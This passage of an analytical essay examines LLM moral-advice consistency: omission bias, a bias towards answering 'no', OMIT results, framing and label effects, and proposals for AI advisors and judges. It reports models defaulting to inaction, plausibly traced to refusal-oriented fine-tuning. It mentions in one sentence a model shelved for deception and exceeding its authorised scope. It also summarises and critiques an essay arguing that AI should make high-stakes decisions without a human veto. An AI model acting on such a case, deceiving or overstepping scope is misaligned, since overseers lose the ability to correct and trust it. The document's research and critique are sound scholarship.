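Ruth could also ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Chatbots like this run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing or answer a question. A model has nothing to gain from her decision and won't have to nurse her father, but wording might still sway it, as it sways Arden, who has nothing to gain either. Researchers have therefore given models the kinds of consistency test that psychologists give people.

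### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing models with people. In the first, models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the 22 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

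In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did and usually recommended doing nothing. Dolan reports that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. If that is right, we can't explain their preference for inaction just by saying that they take moral rules more seriously than we do.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the people, but only when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

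The second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models, unlike the people, also had a bias towards answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. These answers contradict each other because both questions present the same choice.

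A preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no" often produce the same answer, so a tester needs several questions to tell them apart. The table shows how three advisers would answer four questions about Ruth's father. In the first two, the hospital will operate only if Ruth signs a form. In the last two, it has booked the operation and will go ahead unless she cancels.

| Question | Adviser who favours the operation | Adviser who favours doing nothing | Adviser who favours "no" |
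| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should she sign the form? | Yes | No | No |
| Should she leave the form unsigned? | No | Yes | No |
| Should she cancel the operation? | No | No | No |
| Should she let the operation go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two advisers agree about signing and about cancelling, so nobody could tell them apart from those two questions alone.

GPT-4o may be an exception to the tendency to say "no". *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, excludes it from that finding. In the third study, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and both biases appeared again. According to 404 Media, changing the wording shifted the answers of the study's 491 human participants by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and those of the four models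 by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. If these figures are the difference in how often the same option is chosen under the two wordings, and one option is right, the average error rate is at least half that difference, or about 2 per cent for the people, 5 per cent for the steadiest model and 17 per cent for the least steady.

### Where the biases may come from

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model to predict text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further towards the kind of answers they want. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases were caused by efforts to make the model behave as its company and users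 wished.

A developer who rewards a chatbot for refusing dangerous requests also rewards it for saying "no" and for not acting, and the chatbot may carry these habits over to questions where doing nothing is no safer.

The evidence comes from one family of models, though. A model trained only to predict text might also answer yes-or-no questions erratically, and random answers show no bias in either direction. Centaur is better evidence because it was also fine-tuned, but on records of what people chose. What developers reward may therefore matter, rather than fine-tuning as such. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes research with a similar result, in which Centaur matched human behaviour much better, even on tasks outside its training.

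### How OMIT builds its pairs

Thirteen moral dilemmas are too few for a close comparison of individual models. Lee and colleagues built OMIT, a test set with 218 pairs of questions. Each pair works like the injured deer example, where a friend will kill the deer only if asked to in one version and will kill it unless stopped in the other. A model shows omission bias if it answers "no" both times and action bias if it answers "yes" both times.

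Lee and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an older collection as pairs. They told it to keep the same people and the same two outcomes in both versions, so the friend is also standing by the deer in the first version, waiting to be told what to do. They also told it not to give the friend's role to a boss or a commander, because a model might then say "no" out of deference.

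Some pairs involve only one person's decision. In one pair, someone who is short of money owes an old debt to a rich relative. In the first case she hasn't begun to repay it, and in the second she has scheduled a bank transfer that will go through tomorrow unless she cancels it. If she does nothing in both cases, she can't explain this by saying that she had no right to overrule a friend's decision, as someone might in the deer pair.

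The researchers then looked for dilemmas on which moral theories conflict. They had a smaller model answer each pair as five characters:

- a utilitarian
- a Kantian, who follows rules that everyone could follow
- a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do
- a care ethicist, who puts the needs of people who depend on us first
- a contractualist, who looks for the act that nobody affected could reasonably reject

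A pair stayed in the test if at least one character consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the other. Of 657 usable pairs, 218 met this condition.

This selection makes OMIT a hard test. Across the eight models in the main experiment, omission bias appeared in about 30 per cent of the selected pairs, but only 17 per cent of a random sample of all usable pairs. Ruth shouldn't expect a model to contradict itself this often on everyday questions.

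### Why the least omission bias is not the least bias

Each model received the two versions in separate requests and had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. The table gives the results for the eight main models and for five more, marked with asterisks, that Lee and colleagues tested in an appendix. "12B" in a model's name means it has 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

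The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the accuracy limit for their consistency figures, assuming that each dilemma has one right outcome, which is the same in both versions.

| Model | "No" twice (omission bias) | "Yes" twice (action bias) | Same outcome both times | Possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 28–72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 27–73% |
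| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 24–76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 17–83% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 18–82% |
| GLM-4.6* | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 14–86% |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 12–88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 9–91% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 9–91% |
| Grok 4.3* | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | 13–87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 8–92% |
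| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 14–86% |
| GPT-4o* | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | 7–93% |

Of the eight main models, Gemini 2.0 Flash has the least omission bias but the most action bias, and it favoured the same outcome in only 71.0 per cent of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B has more omission bias but favoured the same outcome in 84.4 per cent. Ranking the models by omission bias alone would put Gemini first, although two others, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, were more consistent.

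Given its consistency, Llama's accuracy could be anywhere from 8 to 92 per cent. If Llama and Gemini are each right on 70 per cent of the pairs they answer consistently, Llama's accuracy is about 67 per cent and Gemini's about 64. But if Gemini were right on 75 per cent of its consistent pairs, it would be more accurate than Llama. A small difference in the quality of their values could therefore outweigh their difference in consistency.

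Gemma 3 12B's contradictions clearly show bias and not just noise, since it answered "no" both times in 120 pairs and "yes" both times in 2. It was less consistent than someone tossing a coin, who would favour the same outcome in half of the pairs on average. Grok 4.3 answered "no" both times in 26 pairs and "yes" both times in 32. That looks more like noise, although opposite biases on different kinds of dilemma could produce the same split.

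In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, since the models may differ in their training as well as their size.

In both versions of every OMIT pair, "no" means inaction, so the scoring can't distinguish a model that prefers inaction from one that prefers the word "no". Cheung and colleagues found that most models lean towards "no", so some of what OMIT counts as omission bias is probably a preference for that word. GPT-4o, which may not share this leaning, has the lowest omission bias of the thirteen models, which is consistent with this explanation but is only one case. Gemini's action bias might likewise be a leaning towards "yes". The consistency figures don't have this problem, because a model that favours opposite outcomes in the two versions has contradicted itself whatever the cause.

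A model could also score perfectly on OMIT and still have biases that the test doesn't cover. For example, *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars.

### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the models steadier by changing the prompt, the text a model receives. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

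| Instruction | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Same outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue against that answer, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the case with the default reversed, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

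The last two instructions made most of the models more biased, although they sound like good advice for people. Arguing against the first answer raised omission bias in six of the eight models. Imagining the reversed case raised it in all eight, and Gemini's rate rose from 6.3 to 68.3 per cent.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that must answer before reasoning tends to choose inaction in hard cases, then reasons in defence of that choice. The two more successful instructions had the model reason before answering. Schwitzgebel suspected something similar of the philosophers who accepted a principle after the order of the cases had shaped their verdicts.

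To test this explanation, the researchers examined the models' step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model had said "no" twice when answering immediately. In 270 of these, the new answers were consistent, and the reasoning appealed to moral principles or duties in 61 per cent of them. In another 174, the model still said "no" twice, and it appealed to principles in 45 per cent. In the remaining 73, the model now said "yes" twice, and it appealed to principles in 62 per cent. The difference between the first two groups supports the explanation, but models appealed to principles about as often when they exchanged one contradiction for another as when they became consistent.

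The averages also hide large differences. Thinking step by step reduced the omission bias of Llama 3.1 70B from 11.0 to 8.7 per cent but raised its action bias from 4.6 to 16.5 per cent, so its consistency fell from 84.4 to 74.8 per cent. Asking the model to state a principle before answering cut its omission bias to 1.4 per cent but still left it less consistent than it was without either prompt. The same instruction raised the omission bias of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent. Anyone using such a prompt would need to test it on their chosen model and measure both omission and action bias.

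In *CogBias*, a study outside ethics, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that a prompt's effect depends on the bias. Instructions meant to reduce bias made models much less likely to favour an option because of its place in a list, but worsened a group of judgement biases that includes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

### Option labels

Researchers can avoid "yes" and "no" by offering a choice between labelled options, but the labels and their order also affect models' answers. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was asked about its political orientation more than a thousand times. The model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6 per cent of runs when that option came last in the list, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent when that came last. The three models that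 Huang and colleagues tested favoured the first option instead, picking it 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed how much bias can damage a study of moral judgement. They re-examined Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, in which the brakes of a driverless car fail and a model chooses who will die. Takemoto used up to 50,000 such choices per model to estimate how much each one favours, for instance, the young over the old. He reported that most of the models, like most people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

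Oh and Demberg first reproduced his results for a small model, Llama 2 7B. They then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always either chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

A model that always chooses (B) should appear to have no preferences, but it seemed to have some because Takemoto's method had distributed the options unevenly. Choosing Case 1 favoured larger groups over smaller ones, pets over humans and men over women, each in about 75 per cent of the relevant choices. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer larger groups, pets and men.

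Two versions of a model called OLMo picked "Case 2" more than 95 per cent of the time. Once Oh and Demberg had balanced the options, these models showed almost no preference on many of the questions. GPT-4 and some other large models did have preferences, but many of these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto reported.

The researchers then gave each choice to four models in sixteen forms that varied the labels, order, punctuation and phrasing. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all sixteen forms for 12.6 per cent of the choices. The other three did so for at most 1.3 per cent. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

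That conclusion is too strong for the larger model, because requiring sixteen matching answers is a strict test. If each of fifteen rewordings independently had a 13 per cent chance of changing a judge's answer, she would give sixteen matching answers only about 12 per cent of the time.

Oh and Demberg also tested choices between groups that differed in only one main respect, and counted how often three forms of the same question did not all produce the same answer. Random answers would be inconsistent 75 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was inconsistent 16 per cent of the time when choosing between humans and pets, 22 per cent between more and fewer people, 59 per cent between young and old people, and 70 per cent between men and women.

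A fair judge may have no preference between saving a man and saving a woman, and letting an option's label break the tie is no more unjust than tossing a coin. Labels therefore had the most influence on choices that may have no right answer. Oh and Demberg also report that models were highly accurate, in various forms of the question, when choosing between killing people and sparing them.

Label sensitivity discredits studies that used a single form of each question with unbalanced options, especially those claiming that small models prefer one group of people to another. It is less damaging to the findings of Cheung and colleagues, who deliberately varied the wording and, according to Dolan, found the same biases with different prompting methods. OMIT falls between these cases. Its pairs reveal contradictions, but its main results come from one format, so a change of punctuation might reverse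 the order of two models with similar scores.

### Wording that may carry information

A much larger survey found that wording had a large effect, though one that is harder to interpret. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living human chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive regardless, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials when the wording began with the safety of choosing A, and in 68.8 per cent when it mentioned that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 per cent.

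Wang and Zhang regard the two wordings as logically equivalent, and they are, except in an exact tie. But the risk of choosing B depends on what other people do. If everyone reads the same wording and is influenced by it, a sensible voter should expect more people to choose B after reading the second version, which makes B safer for her. A model that changes its answer for this reason isn't making a mistake. The deer's fate, by contrast, doesn't depend on how other people would answer the question.

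### Famous dilemmas and recognisable tests

A test may also have appeared in a model's training data. Many books and web pages discuss the disease problem and the trolley cases, and many of them explain the mistake that people are supposed to make. A model trained on this text might answer both versions of the disease problem in the same way and still be swayed by how a choice is worded on a hospital ward. Or it might repeat the usual human answers, including the framing effect, because they are so common in the text. Either way, its answers reveal little about how it would judge an unfamiliar case.

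This risk, known as contamination, is greatest when researchers reuse well-known questions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley and footbridge cases to two models, a thousand times each. That many repetitions measure a model's noise well, but they can't show whether the model is judging the case or recalling it. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* took dilemmas from earlier studies, some of them already published, and kept the exact wording to compare the models' answers with people's. Using the same wording makes the comparison fairer, but it is still unfair in that only the models may have been trained on the questions.

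New questions reduce the risk that a model has seen the test material in training, but they do not remove it. OMIT's pairs are new, but they come from a published collection of dilemmas. The Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues used is public, and readers post their verdicts under the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues also intend to release OMIT, so a later model might do well on it because it was trained on it. To check, a tester could write fresh pairs with the same structure. If a model changed its answer on 5 per cent of the published pairs but 30 per cent of the fresh ones, memorisation would be the most likely explanation.

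Even a new question can look like a test. OMIT's requests begin by telling the model that it is answering a moral dilemma, and they tell it not to hedge. Ruth would be more likely to describe her father's illness over several messages and then ask what to do. If a model has learnt to be especially careful with anything that resembles an exam, it will score better on the test than it would in a conversation like hers. It could also score worse, because in a conversation it could set out both sides and decline to choose. In one respect models are easier to test than people, because a model that receives the two versions in separate requests can't remember its first answer and match it.

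### Older and newer models

Most of the models in these studies are old. Cheung and colleagues tested models released by 2024, and Oh and Demberg's go back to 2023. OMIT appeared in 2026, but six of its eight main models date from 2024 or early 2025. The more recent ones, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3, still contradicted themselves on between 18 and 36 per cent of the pairs.

Still newer models may also have these biases. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on economic decisions in which advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about what to believe. On questions about preferences, however, models' answers became more like humans' as the models became larger or more advanced. Moral dilemmas may be closer to questions about preferences, since nobody can calculate the answer. If fine-tuning causes the biases, they could also grow or shrink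 whenever a developer changes what the training rewards.

Ruth can avoid several of these difficulties by testing the model she plans to use on her own question. Her father's case isn't in any textbook and doesn't look like an exam. She could ask whether to sign the form, whether to leave it unsigned, whether to cancel a booked operation and whether to let it go ahead. She should ask each question several times in separate conversations, because a single changed answer might be noise. If all four answers favour the operation, then neither a bias towards inaction nor a bias towards answering "no" has decided the advice. If all four answers are "no", she has learnt nothing about the operation.

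## The argument that artificial judges deserve more trust than human ones

Suppose a chatbot passes Ruth's test. It favours the operation whichever of the four questions she asks, while Arden still changes his mind when the wording changes. She might conclude that its moral judgement deserves more trust than his. The same reasoning can be applied to machines and humans in general:

1. Human moral judgement is biased.
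2. Developers can make an artificial system less biased than a human.
3. The less biased of two reasoners warrants more confidence.
4. So the system's moral judgement warrants more confidence than a human's.

Human judges are biased, and even ethics professors change their verdicts depending on the order in which they see the cases. But bias does the most damage when a question is close. An unbiased machine would improve little on human judgement in cases like pushing a man in front of the trolley, which people condemned regardless of the order.

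The second step is about what developers can do, so it supports only the conclusion that some system could one day deserve more confidence. Anyone who applies the argument to a current chatbot has to show that this chatbot is less biased. Cheung and colleagues compared four models with people, and wording swayed all four more than it swayed the people. Those models are old, though, and developers have an advantage over anyone trying to improve Arden, because they can ask a model thousands of paired questions and retrain it on its contradictions.

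The third step is false as stated because it omits the condition "all else equal". A biased doctor can be more accurate than an unbiased one whose answers vary widely. The argument also needs the premise that the system is at least as good as the human in every other way that matters, including knowledge, steadiness, values and honesty. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and exceeding its authorised scope, faults that tests of bias do not measure. Even with that premise, the argument only ranks the two judges, and Ruth might have good reason to rely on neither.

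Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people on one of these other qualities, the skill of noticing which facts matter morally. They asked 590 people which of two answers about a short moral story was better. The stories came from published collections and contained few irrelevant details. No model did significantly worse than the human answers, and four of the six did better at picking out the important facts, even though the researchers had selected the best human answer to each story. The researchers then wrote twelve new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts.

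A model that overlooks details in the middle of long messages could still pass every consistency test. Suppose Ruth mentions, partway through a long message about hospital parking, that her father has twice pulled out his drip. A chatbot that overlooks this will probably do so however she words her question.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

We can avoid relying on a machine's values by having it use ours. Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor, software that takes a person's moral principles, gathers the relevant facts and recommends whatever fits those principles best. Someone who cares about animals might ask it for a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. If she can't state her principles, the software works out rules from her answers to questions about various situations.

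The proposal starts from three human failings. People process information badly, because they lack time or, for example, because fear makes an outcome seem more probable than it is. They make judgements that conflict with their own standards, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of people committed to equality. They also fail to do what they think is right. As an example, Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that low blood sugar makes couples more aggressive towards each other.

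Only the second failing and part of the first are biases. In the main everyday example, a woman who wants to recycle an empty cup puts it in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. An adviser as biased as she is could help her if it knew these facts. The case for the adviser therefore depends more on its knowledge than on its freedom from bias.

Its advice is also conditional. It tells Ruth what to do if she thinks she should respect her father's wishes above all, or if she thinks she should prolong his life whenever possible, but she has to choose between these principles herself. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make people reconsider sometimes. A utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give away most of her income might decide to give a third of it, or might give up utilitarianism. The advice could be very useful to her, but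 she would have to judge for herself whether it or the principle was at fault.

An advisor that applied any principle its user gave it would serve cruel users as well as kind ones. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have a panel of moral experts add filters, for example to stop it from recommending killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. The filters would also settle disputed moral questions for every user. If the advisor may never recommend killing but may recommend letting someone die, its programmers have assumed that the difference between acts and omissions matters morally. If it counts refusing an operation as killing, they have assumed the opposite, and users will never hear a case for refusal from it.

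### A second opinion for a tired surgeon

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also want to help people apply their own values, and explain in more detail how to find out what those values are. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. These difficulties match the three sources of error their method addresses: confusion, ignorance and bias.

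The method has five main steps:

1. Ask doctors and the public which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. Clarify the list and check it with new participants.
3. Describe pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient and one who has waited longer, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to toss a coin.
4. Train a program to predict each participant's choices from those features.
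5. Adjust the predictions to show what the participant would choose if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record or having children to look after should matter.

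The last step is meant to correct for bias, ignorance and confusion, so that the program does more than imitate its user. To reduce bias, the researchers would hide features such as race from both the participants and the program. Because a postcode can still reveal a patient's probable race, they would also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike and correct for any gap. To measure ignorance, they would give some participants more information and see how their choices changed. To detect confusion, they might show three features of each patient in some cases and nine in others. They could also study how wording affects choices and predict what people would choose if they had seen both versions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of these corrections.

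Bias is one of the program's three targets, and the program relies on people's own views of what is irrelevant to correct it. If nearly all the participants shared a prejudice and defended it, the program would preserve it.

The surgeon would still make the decision, using the program as a second opinion. Suppose he has to choose between two patients. 80 per cent of the time he makes the choice he would make if rested and informed, and the program predicts that choice 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 74 per cent of nights, and when they agree they will be right about 97 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the program will be right about 69 per cent of the time, so he would have good reason to stop and think.

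But "right" here only means that the choice matches his own better judgement. If he undervalues older patients even when rested, the program will have learnt to do the same, and their agreement will make him more confident in a mistake.

### Handing decisions to reflective machines

A much bolder proposal, from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), is that future AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions instead of humans, and that these systems should revise their values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Forethought published it as a personal guest post.

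The essay gives three main reasons for expecting machines to decide better: virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim to make a system compassionate and honourable, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. A more intelligent system could solve problems that are too hard for humans, and a faster one could keep up with rapid changes in technology. The essay does not list freedom from bias among these reasons, although some of its historical evidence concerns bias. Nearly every past society oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first without serious moral errors. Its more frequent complaint is that people seldom think about what is right and often ignore the answer when they know it.

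*Can AI do philosophy?*, a companion essay by Bentham's Bulldog, says that human intuitions often go wrong, for example because we can't picture how large a problem is, and that superintelligence would presumably not have the standard biases. The essay offers no evidence for this premise about bias. Experiments on economic decisions give some reason to doubt it, since models' answers about preferences became more like humans' as the models became more advanced.

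Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think freedom from bias is enough, and sets demanding conditions for handing power to AI systems. We should first have strong evidence that they are not secretly pursuing other aims. They should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their minds, stable in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. They should already have a good record on smaller matters, such as running a company.

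The philosophical part seems hard to check. One suggestion is that philosophers grade the first systems, which then grade slightly better ones, and so on. Another, which the companion essay credits to Carl Shulman, is to build several systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one about ethics. The author sees about a 60 per cent chance that we could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but concedes that good reasoning may not reach those answers if it starts from the wrong intuitions. This is a serious weakness in the second suggestion, because the coherent Caligula could be an excellent mathematician and forecaster and still be wrong about ethics.

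The essay also argues against leaving humans with a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But we know Carlsen is the better player because he wins. No human or machine has a comparable record for moral decisions, so a human who disagrees with the machine can't yet assume that its judgement is better than hers.

### Who goes free before trial

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, examines bail decisions in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law there told judges to consider the risk that a released defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from past cases. In simulations, its decisions could reduce missed court appearances by up to about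 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the program would release a man whom the judge jailed, we can't check whether the program is right. Perhaps the judge noticed something about him in the courtroom that wasn't in the records.

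The researchers avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each see a hundred similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases ninety while the strict judge releases eighty. The program selects the ten defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's ninety and counts them as jailed. The courts know how all ninety behaved after release, so the comparison doesn't require guesses about anyone who was in jail. The results in the table are invented.

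| Who decides | Released | Jailed | Released defendants who miss court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 20 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the program | 80 | 20 | 11 |

In this example, the program jails as many people as the strict judge, but fewer of those it releases miss court. The method can show what would happen if a court jailed more of a lenient judge's defendants, but not what would happen if it released more of them. It also requires that the two judges see similar defendants.

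Less bias explains only part of the gains. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that passing influences such as mood had made their decisions noisier. The risk program also predicted better. The researchers reported that it could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

The program predicted whether a defendant would return to court, which is a factual question. A court still has to decide how great the risk must be before it may jail an unconvicted defendant. A judge who released a mother because she had nobody to look after her children may have made a worse prediction than the program but a better decision. The study therefore supports using machines to make predictions that moral decisions depend on. If the hospital had a program that accurately predicted recovery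 times, Ruth should probably prefer its figure to Arden's, but she would still have to decide whether a long recovery was worth it.

### Precedent and sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the judge's whole task, which was to decide an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. They were repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings in similar cases).

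Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students had responded the same way, while professional judges did the opposite and decided according to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, without success. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions, so it would be hasty to conclude that judges ignore precedent.

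GPT-4o was less biased than the judges if sympathy should make no difference. That is a reasonable standard for an appeal about whether a court applied the law correctly, since a likeable man can be guilty. Sentencing is different. A judge who gave a defendant a shorter sentence for having a kind face would be biased, and embarrassed to state the reason in court. But if the defendant had risked his life to warn villagers of an attack, the judge could openly give that as a reason for a shorter sentence, and many people would think worse of a judge who ignored it.

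"Sympathy" covers both kinds of influence, so an experiment has to vary them separately to find out whether a judge is biased. A system that responded to neither would avoid one fault but have another. If no prompt could make it respond to the warning, a court should not let it pass sentence, however fair it was in other respects. Ruth has a similar reason for caution, because her father's terror of hospitals arouses sympathy but also affects how much the operation would distress him.

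Following precedent faithfully is not always good either. In the 1850s, American judges who sent escaped slaves back to their owners were often applying the law correctly. A machine that did the same would have been consistent, and sympathy for the people in front of it would not have affected its rulings.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges rather than fully replace them. Some judges and scholars hope for a smaller gain in objectivity from using language models as evidence of how ordinary people understand a law's wording. Pruss and Allen criticise this hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. One reason to share their doubts is that small changes to a prompt's wording can alter a model's answer, so a judge who chooses the prompt may also be choosing the result.

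### Whether a less biased model is a neutral one

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) attack the argument's third step most directly, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They agree that developers should reduce social stereotypes, but they distinguish these from cognitive biases, which they consider often useful adaptations. A physician may describe a treatment in terms of survival because it is the best one available and the patient needs reassurance while deciding. A patient who responds to this wording is responding to information about the alternatives.

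Responding to wording can be reasonable when the wording carries information, but this defence doesn't cover cases where it carries none. If a computer chose at random whether to show a patient the survival rate or the death rate, a patient whose decision depended on the wording would be letting chance decide. A tester can choose the wording at random in this way and count only the changes in judgement that still occur.

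Their other main point, which is harder to answer, is that a developer who removes a bias has to decide what to replace it with. If a driverless car never changes course, even when turning would kill one pedestrian instead of three, its developer could make it turn. That would be a moral decision about the one pedestrian, but leaving the car alone would be a decision too. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "no" both to arranging an operation and to cancelling one contradicts itself. Its developer could make it consistent by training it either to favour operations or to oppose them, and it would do equally well on a consistency test either way.

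Dentella and colleagues add that how well a bias works varies between cultures, age groups and circumstances, while companies offer the same models almost everywhere. Whoever decides which biases to keep therefore spreads one set of values to people who may not share it.

An adviser that used each person's own principles would partly avoid this problem, though someone else would still choose its filters. A developer could also train a model to point out that its answer depends on a disputed question. Neither reply shows that removing bias leaves pure reasoning behind. But Dentella and colleagues' title is compatible with the comparative claim that, if two models have equally good values and equal knowledge, the one whose advice does not change with irrelevant wording is the better adviser.

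### Whether moral advice needs a person behind it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object even to a machine with excellent values. His paper *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) describes a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With great effort, the doctors could probably keep the father alive for another ten years, in poorer health than before. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps soundly that night.

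Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, unlike Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to mend his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, because anyone with the right skills could solve these problems for them. But Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. If Adam later comes to think the advice was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and having used the best app available won't console him.

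Adam's real mistake seems to be that he stopped thinking, and he would have been just as foolish to telephone the ethicists and obey the majority. In reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story so that Adam consults an AI called Hal, which knows his and his father's values and history. This Adam realises that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with his choice. He seems blameless, and he would be equally responsible if his adviser were human.

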